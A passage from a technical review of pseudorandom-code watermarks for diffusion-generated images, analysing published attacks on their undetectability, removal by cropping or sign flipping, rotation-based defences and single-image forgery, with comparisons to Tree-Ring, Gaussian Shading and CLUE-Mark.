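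| $t=5$ | $2^{56}$ | $2^{34}$ | 1 in 107,000 | $2^{51}$ |
| $t=6$ | $2^{70}$ | $2^{40}$ | 1 in 31 million | $2^{50}$ |
| $t=7$ | $2^{84}$ | $2^{45}$ | 1 in 6.6 billion | $2^{49}$ |

Keeping the encoding key secret adds little security at $t=3$, because an ordinary computer can carry out the attack with or without the key. At $t=7$, the attack is practical for someone who has the key, but hardly anyone has the computing power to carry it out without the key.

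In the first attack, the adversary uses the published key to find a few of the secret parity checks, then tests whether they hold in suspect images. Wang and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 128 keys and 16 images per key. At $t=3$ they found an average of 5.8 checks per key and reached a true positive rate of 93% with no false positives. These rates must refer to groups of images, since six checks on a single image could not rule out false positives. At $t=4$ they found at least one check for only 79% of the keys, and the true positive rate fell to 66% while the false positive rate rose to 4%. They did not test larger values of $t$ on images, so the $2^{45}$ figure for $t=7$ is a calculation.

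The second attack exploits repeated rows in $G$. The generator makes most rows by adding up earlier ones, so two rows can be identical by chance. The codeword bits at those two positions then have a fixed relation in every image, apart from noise. Wang and colleagues call such keys weak. At $t=3$, every key they generated was weak, with about 15 repeated rows on average, and the attack had a true positive rate of 96%, again with no false positives. At $t=4$, 2.3% of keys were weak, more than the 0.4% their formula predicts. For larger $t$, weak keys are so rare that an adversary would have to target very many providers to find one.

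This result also shows that the ResNet18 experiment proves little. The keys in that experiment almost certainly had repeated rows too, so the training images contained pairs of linked signs. These pairs are about the simplest pattern the code could leave, yet the network did no better than chance.

Hiding the model's weights would not stop these attacks. Wang and colleagues repeated them at $t=3$, using the autoencoders of other models to recover the signs. The true positive rates were 95% and 100% with Stable Diffusion 2.0, and 61% and 95% with the older version 1.5. But both models are closely related to the target, and a model with an unrelated latent space might be harder to attack.

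### The removal test

The third attack targets robustness. The encoder flips about 1.8% of the codeword bits at random. An attacker who worked out which ones would know the underlying codeword exactly and could change the image where it damages the watermark most. Wang and colleagues estimate that finding the flipped bits takes $2^{57}$ operations for $t=3$, or about $10^{17}$, which is large but not impossible. The attacker would have to repeat this work for every image, because the encoder chooses the flips afresh each time. The number of operations falls as $t$ grows, because the encoder then flips fewer bits.

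They report removing the watermark from 67% of 100 images when no pixel value could change by more than 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, and from 89% and 96% with limits of 12 and 16. But the test seems to have skipped the demanding step of recovering the noise. According to the instructions published with the code, one script generates the marked images and saves intermediate results, and a second script uses those results to alter the images. The instructions don't include running the noise recovery. The success rates therefore show what someone could do if they already had the codeword, and the effort needed to obtain it has only been estimated.

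### Proposed repairs

Wang and colleagues suggest three remedies, each with a cost.

- **Larger parameters.** To bring the first attack up to $2^{128}$ operations, a common standard in cryptography, a code with $t=15$ would need about $2^{20}$ positions and one with $t=9$ would need $2^{32}$. The noise attack requires more than $2^{24}$ positions whatever the sparsity. The largest latent they consider has $2^{16}$.
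- **A different key generator.** It would draw the parity checks at random first and then compute $G$ from them, which makes repeated rows very unlikely. This takes time proportional to $n^3$ instead of $n^2$.
- **More noise and no belief propagation.** Heavier deliberate noise makes the noise attack more expensive. Giving up belief propagation for reading messages would allow a larger $t$. Both changes leave less tolerance for damage to the image.

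The new key generator does not suit $t=3$. If 15,787 checks each use three random positions, about 900 of the 16,384 positions appear in none of them. That leaves about 15,475 positions, which is fewer than the number of checks, so the checks cannot all be linearly independent. Gunn and colleagues' proof of the false positive rate needs that independence, so a provider would have to use fewer checks or a larger $t$.

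### Codes with stronger security

Even with $t$ growing like $\log n$, an exhaustive search takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps, which is more than any polynomial but much less than the exponential time that cryptographers prefer. Christ and colleagues show that all earlier pseudorandom codes have this weakness and that it is hard to avoid. Suppose a codeword contains some random bits and one further bit computed from them, and this further bit usually survives noise. Then it must be correlated with the sum of some small set of the random bits, and an adversary can search for that set.

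Their alternative scrambles a known error-correcting code, such as the Reed–Solomon code. A secret permutation rearranges the positions, others relabel the symbols at each position, and the encoder adds random errors. Undetectability follows from a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture, that the scrambled codewords look random. The best attacks may take time $2^{n^c}$ for some constant $c$. The watermark would also survive a limited number of errors chosen by someone who knows the key, so a provider could publish the detector without making the mark easier to remove.

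The evidence for the conjecture is encouraging but recent. The conjecture follows from an older assumption used in private information retrieval, and for small alphabets, up to about $\log n$ codewords are provably close to random. The paper also shows that omitting any of the three kinds of scrambling can make the code insecure. The construction works only with a secret key, and Christ and colleagues developed it mainly for text. They give no parameters for a latent of 16,384 numbers, so its value for images is unknown.

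Other recent work still relies on the LPN assumptions used by Christ and Gunn. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to build codes that tolerate insertions and deletions, which matter more for text than for a latent whose positions are fixed. Its survey of earlier constructions includes one by Ghentiyala and Guruswami that needs no unproven assumption but protects only against adversaries with limited memory.

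*CLUE-MARK* (Shehata, Kolluri and Saxena, 2024) hides the signal in the continuous values of the latent instead of using a code. It divides the latent into 512 blocks of 32 numbers and treats each block as a point in 32-dimensional space. The points follow a Gaussian distribution in every direction except a secret one, along which they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. The key holder projects the recovered points onto this direction and checks whether they cluster at regular intervals. Finding the direction without the key is the continuous learning with errors problem, which for suitable parameters is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

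However, the experiments use parameters that this result does not cover. The original hardness proof requires a layer density $\gamma$ of at least $2\sqrt{32}\approx 11.3$, and Shehata and colleagues use 2, because closer layers are harder to recover after inversion. They justify this with simulated attacks and recommend the setting only if the adversary has no more than 1,000 points, but two images already contain 1,024. In their simulations an attack at $\gamma=1$ needs several thousand points, and doubling $\gamma$ increases the number about tenfold, so about a hundred images from one key might be enough to break the scheme at $\gamma=2$, at least if inversion were exact. The PRC watermark at $t=3$ has a similar gap between theorem and practice, but it tolerates far more damage to the image. CLUE-Mark's detector separates marked from unmarked images almost perfectly when they are unedited,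 and still works after light JPEG compression and small changes in brightness, but fails after cropping or rotation.

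## Robustness to removal and forgery

An undetectable watermark can still be easy to remove, so Gunn and colleagues tested robustness separately by applying ten kinds of attack to the PRC watermark and eight other schemes.

### Ten attacks on nine schemes

Five of the attacks were ordinary edits: brightness changes, contrast changes, blur, added noise and JPEG compression. Three were regeneration attacks, which pass the image through a generative model or a neural compression network to try to remove the mark. In the last two, the attacker trains a classifier to recognise the mark and then alters the image until the classifier misclassifies it.

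At a false positive rate of 1% and with $t=3$, none of these attacks lowered the PRC detector's true positive rate below 99% while keeping the FID under 70. Watermarked images had an FID of about 64 before any attack. JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered the true positive rate to 94%, but it also raised the FID to about 75 and visibly blurred the images. The FID limit is only a rough test of whether an attacked image is still worth having, because FID compares whole sets of images. Regeneration sometimes improved the FID while changing the textures and style of individual images.

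The classifier attack shows the clearest difference from Tree-Ring. Once a network has learned Tree-Ring's fixed pattern, the attacker can remove the watermark with little effect on image quality. The network could not learn the PRC watermark, so the attacker had nothing to optimise against. An attacker who found the parity checks, which is feasible at $t=3$, might do better.

Gunn and colleagues call the PRC watermark the most robust of the three schemes that affect image quality least, but the other two, DwtDct and DwtDctSvd, are older post-processing methods. The paper describes the PRC watermark only as competitive with the most robust schemes, which change the images more.

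In principle, Gaussian Shading with one fixed key should tolerate more damage than the PRC watermark. All 16,384 signs are known in advance, and at a false positive rate of 1% its detector needs only 50.9% of them to match. The PRC detector uses parity checks because the signs are new for every image, and at $t=3$ it fails once about 35.5% of them are wrong. Undetectability across many images therefore reduces robustness somewhat.

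Gunn and colleagues also test an embedding attack, in which an attacker who knows the model's image encoder makes small pixel changes to shift the encoded image as far as possible. A provider could keep the encoder private, but Stable Diffusion's is public. At a strength of 2, the attack noticeably degraded the images on close inspection, and the PRC detector still found more than 95% of the watermarks. StegaStamp was the most robust scheme against stronger versions of the attack, but it is a post-processing method that visibly blurs images even before an attack.

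None of these attacks crops, rotates or rescales the picture.

### A slight crop

Francati and colleagues found that the watermark survived noise, blur, colour changes and even JPEG compression at quality 15. They then trimmed 15 pixels from each side of a 512×512 image and enlarged the rest to the original size. The result looks almost the same as the original, but the decoder failed in every one of more than a thousand tests, with a sign error rate close to 50%.

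The table gives their sign error rates for several edits. The last column applies the parity-check formula at $t=3$ and includes the encoder's deliberate noise. The detector needs 51.2% of the checks to hold.

| Edit | Wrong signs | Checks expected to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink to 312×312 and enlarge again | 12.1% | 69.6% |
| Crop and fill the border with black | 16.7% | 63.3% |
| JPEG at quality 15 | 32% | 52.1% |
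| WebP at similar quality | 34% | 51.5% |
| Crop and enlarge (one example) | 48.07% | 50.0% |

Francati and colleagues say that detection failed completely after the crop, but they give separate evidence only for the decoder. The last row suggests they are right about the detector too, since the checks hold no more often than in an unmarked image.

They attribute the effect to interpolation, which recomputes every pixel on a new grid. The first row of the table is evidence against this explanation, because shrinking and enlarging an image also recomputes every pixel but leaves 88% of the signs correct.

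A more likely cause is that the crop moves the picture. Each number in the latent corresponds to a block of 8×8 pixels, and neighbouring numbers have unrelated signs, so a shift of one block is as harmful as replacing the signs at random. The crop moves points near the edge by up to 15 pixels and points near the centre hardly at all. Only about 7% of the picture shifts by less than half a block both horizontally and vertically. If a quarter of the signs are wrong there and half are wrong everywhere else, 48% are wrong overall, close to the measured value. For a crop of 5 pixels the same estimate gives 34%, just within the detector's limit, which fits Francati and colleagues' finding that such a small crop does not reliably remove the mark.

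### What the 50% limit means

Francati and colleagues also prove a general limit on robustness. Suppose an attacker replaces every bit of a codeword with a random bit. About half the bits change, and the result contains no information about the codeword. A detector that still reported a mark would also report one in random strings, so its false positive rate would be too high for it to be useful. No binary scheme can therefore reliably survive independent changes to more than half its bits. For an alphabet of $q$ symbols, the limit is $1-1/q$. The bound is tight, because a code that uses the secret key as its only codeword can tolerate any smaller error rate if it is long enough.

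The theorem applies to symbols that change independently, but a crop leaves most of the noise pattern in the image, slightly out of place. An error rate near 50% after a crop therefore does not mean that the watermark is beyond recovery, contrary to what Francati and colleagues conclude.

A detector could try to undo the crop by shrinking the image and padding its border before inversion, which should bring the error rate close to the 16.7% in the table. It would have to try many crop sizes and positions, and each attempt requires another inversion and adds another chance of a false positive. The provider can easily control the false positives by using a stricter threshold. With a thousand attempts, lowering the false positive rate for each from 1% to 0.001% raises the share of checks that must be satisfied only from 51.2% to 51.9%. Computing time is a bigger problem, especially if the attacker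 may also have rotated or distorted the image.

Tree-Ring should be more robust to this edit. Enlarging a picture by 6% shifts its frequencies by about 6%, which makes little difference to the low frequencies that hold the key.

### Signs that flip cheaply

A removal attack can also target the latent directly. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* that undetectability does not prevent this. The PRC watermark lies entirely in the signs of the latent's values, and values near zero need only a small change to switch sign. An attacker who has estimated the latent of a marked image can therefore find the signs that are easiest to flip without knowing the key or the codeword. Random noise is much less efficient because many of the values it changes keep their sign.

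Changing the signs of the smallest values leaves the latent with the same Gaussian distribution, so the model can still turn it into a good picture. Lee and colleagues say that flipping 5% of the signs this way takes a change with a Euclidean length of about 3 in the latent space, while white noise needs a length of 45, which is 15 times as long. Their detailed results suggest a factor closer to 10. A targeted change of length 2 flips 4.9% of the signs, while white noise of length 12 flips 2.8%, so white noise should need a length of about 20 to flip 5%. Both comparisons assume that the attacker knows the latent exactly.

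On images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attack failed more often than it succeeded. The table shows the results for an attacker who does not know the prompt, with 100 images per setting. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the attacked image with the original and equals 1 if they are identical.

| Length of the change | Marks removed, targeted attack | Marks removed, white noise | SSIM, targeted attack |
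|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 31% | 3% | 0.92 |
| 12 | 43% | 14% | 0.83 |

An attacker who knew the exact latent and prompt did worse, removing 17% of the marks at length 12. Lee and colleagues explain that the detector also uses approximate inversion, so an attacker who uses it works on nearly the same values as the detector.

The results may overstate the danger to the detector. Lee and colleagues count an image as marked if it decodes to a designated message, which is a stricter test than detection. The soft signs in Gunn and colleagues' method should also weaken the attack, because they give little weight to values near zero.

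### Hiding the directions

Lee and colleagues propose a defence that hides which changes affect the signs. Before generating an image, the provider multiplies the latent by a secret random rotation matrix, and before detection it reverses the rotation. Rotation does not change the latent's Gaussian distribution, so the watermark remains undetectable. The attacker no longer knows which directions correspond to individual signs, and any change they make becomes a change in a random direction once the detector reverses the rotation.

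They prove that no efficient attacker can then do noticeably better than white noise of the same length. The proof requires a pseudorandom code and a detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of the original codeword. The second condition rules out, for example, a detector with a hidden trigger that makes it reject certain marked images. In tests, the rotation reduced the targeted attack's effectiveness to that of white noise. It added 1.1 seconds (8.5%) to the time needed to generate each image, and the matrix took up 1.07 GB. Stable Diffusion XL at full resolution has a latent four times as large, so the matrix would need about 17 GB.

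This proof covers an attacker who sees marked images but cannot query the detector. Two of the four authors, Lee and Chang, later broke the defence in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, which assumes an attacker who can submit a large batch of queries, as public detectors might allow. The attacker finds the secret directions by statistically analysing which random changes destroy the mark. The attacker needs to do this only once, because the provider uses the same rotation for every image.

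They used 268 million queries to recover all 16,384 directions to a cosine similarity above 0.85, where 1 is exact. This took about 23 hours on five graphics processors, or more than 600 queries per second on each. At that speed, they must have given latents directly to the detector, without generating and inverting images. If each query to a real service took one second of processing, 268 million queries would take 8.5 years on one processor, though an attacker could spread them over many accounts.

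Lee and Chang's replacement combines a fixed rotation with a new one for each image:

1. The provider draws a random number for the image and encodes it with a pseudorandom code in the signs of half the latent.
2. A keyed function of the same number determines the signs of the other half.
3. The random number also determines a one-time rotation, which the provider applies to the second half.
4. The fixed secret rotation then mixes the two halves.

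The detector reverses the fixed rotation, reads the random number from the first half, and uses it to undo the one-time rotation and check the second half. The first half must tolerate more errors than the second, so that random changes make the second half fail first. The detector's answers then reveal almost nothing about the fixed rotation.

Lee and Chang prove that an efficient attacker with batched queries can do no better than white noise $\sqrt2$ times as long as the attacker's own change. The factor arises because the attacker may learn which directions belong to each half and can concentrate the whole change on one half. The change is then spread over half as many dimensions, so it is $\sqrt2$ times as strong in each.

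The new scheme appears to be less robust to ordinary edits than the original PRC watermark. Its detector found 93% of the marks after JPEG compression at quality 50, whereas Gunn and colleagues reported 94% for the original at quality 20. The experiments differ in other ways, but the gap may arise partly because only half the latent now carries the pseudorandom code. Security against an attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers remains an open problem. Lee and Chang expect such an attacker could recover the fixed rotation, and they suggest limiting the query rate to make this harder in practice.

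Both proofs assume a limit on how far the attacker moves the latent, but that distance is a poor guide to how much the picture changes. The slight crop leaves the picture looking almost unchanged, yet the latent recovered from it is almost unrelated to the original. Two unrelated latents of this size are typically about 180 apart, whereas the targeted attacks moved the latent by at most 30.

### Forgery from a single image

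To test forgery, Gunn and colleagues reversed the classifier attack, altering unmarked images until a trained classifier classified them as marked. This raised the false positive rates of Tree-Ring and StegaStamp well above the intended 1%, but did not work against the PRC watermark, which the classifier could not learn to detect.

Undetectability does not stop a forger from copying a watermark, because the forger can copy a valid codeword without knowing that it is one. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller et al., 2025) describes attacks that need only one marked image and a diffusion model of the forger's own. The forger uses that model to estimate the image's initial latent. One version of the attack then generates a new picture from this latent with a different prompt, and another alters an existing picture until its estimated latent matches.

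Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group, showed in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* that how well this works depends on which models the forger and the provider use. In their tests of the second version, the forger used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and altered each picture in 100 steps, which took 15 to 20 minutes. When the provider used the same model, every forgery passed as watermarked under both Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. When the provider used FLUX.1, which has a different architecture, 14% passed under Tree-Ring and 88% under Gaussian Shading.

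Lee and colleagues report that the PRC watermark resists forgery much better, but that forgery can still succeed if the forger and the provider use the same model. They attribute the resistance to the watermark's pseudorandomness, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, since a forger can copy a codeword without being able to distinguish it from random bits. The PRC detector's limited error tolerance is a more plausible explanation.

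Their measurements on Gaussian Shading images allow a rough check. The mean squared error between the original latent and the forger's reconstruction was 0.53 when both sides used Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 1.24 when the provider used Stable Diffusion XL. If the reconstructed values are also Gaussian with variance 1, the share of wrong signs is $\arccos(1-\mathrm{MSE}/2)/\pi$, or about 24% and 38%. The PRC detector tolerates up to about 35.5% wrong signs at $t=3$, so it should accept the first forgery and reject the second. Gaussian Shading should accept both because it uses a majority vote. This suggests that the PRC watermark resists forgery partly because it is less robust, and that it gives little protection to a provider whose model is public.

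Lee and colleagues also propose checking for forgeries by comparing the recovered latent with the original, since copying through another model distorts the latent. When the provider and the forger both used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the forger generated a new picture, one of their measures ranked a forgery as more suspicious than a genuine image in at least 95% of pairs. When both used Stable Diffusion 3, the figure was 92% to 98%, depending on the watermark. But the PRC watermark uses a new latent for every image, so the provider would have to store every latent, or at least reconstruct its signs from the decoded codeword.

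Gunn and colleagues suggest another defence, combining their watermark with Christ and Gunn's technique for unforgeable attribution. It is not obvious how this would stop someone from reusing a latent. The provider chooses the latent before the picture exists, so a digital signature embedded in it cannot cover the finished picture, and a forger who copies the latent also copies the signature. If the signature covered the prompt instead, a verifier who knew the prompt could at least notice that the forged picture does not match it.
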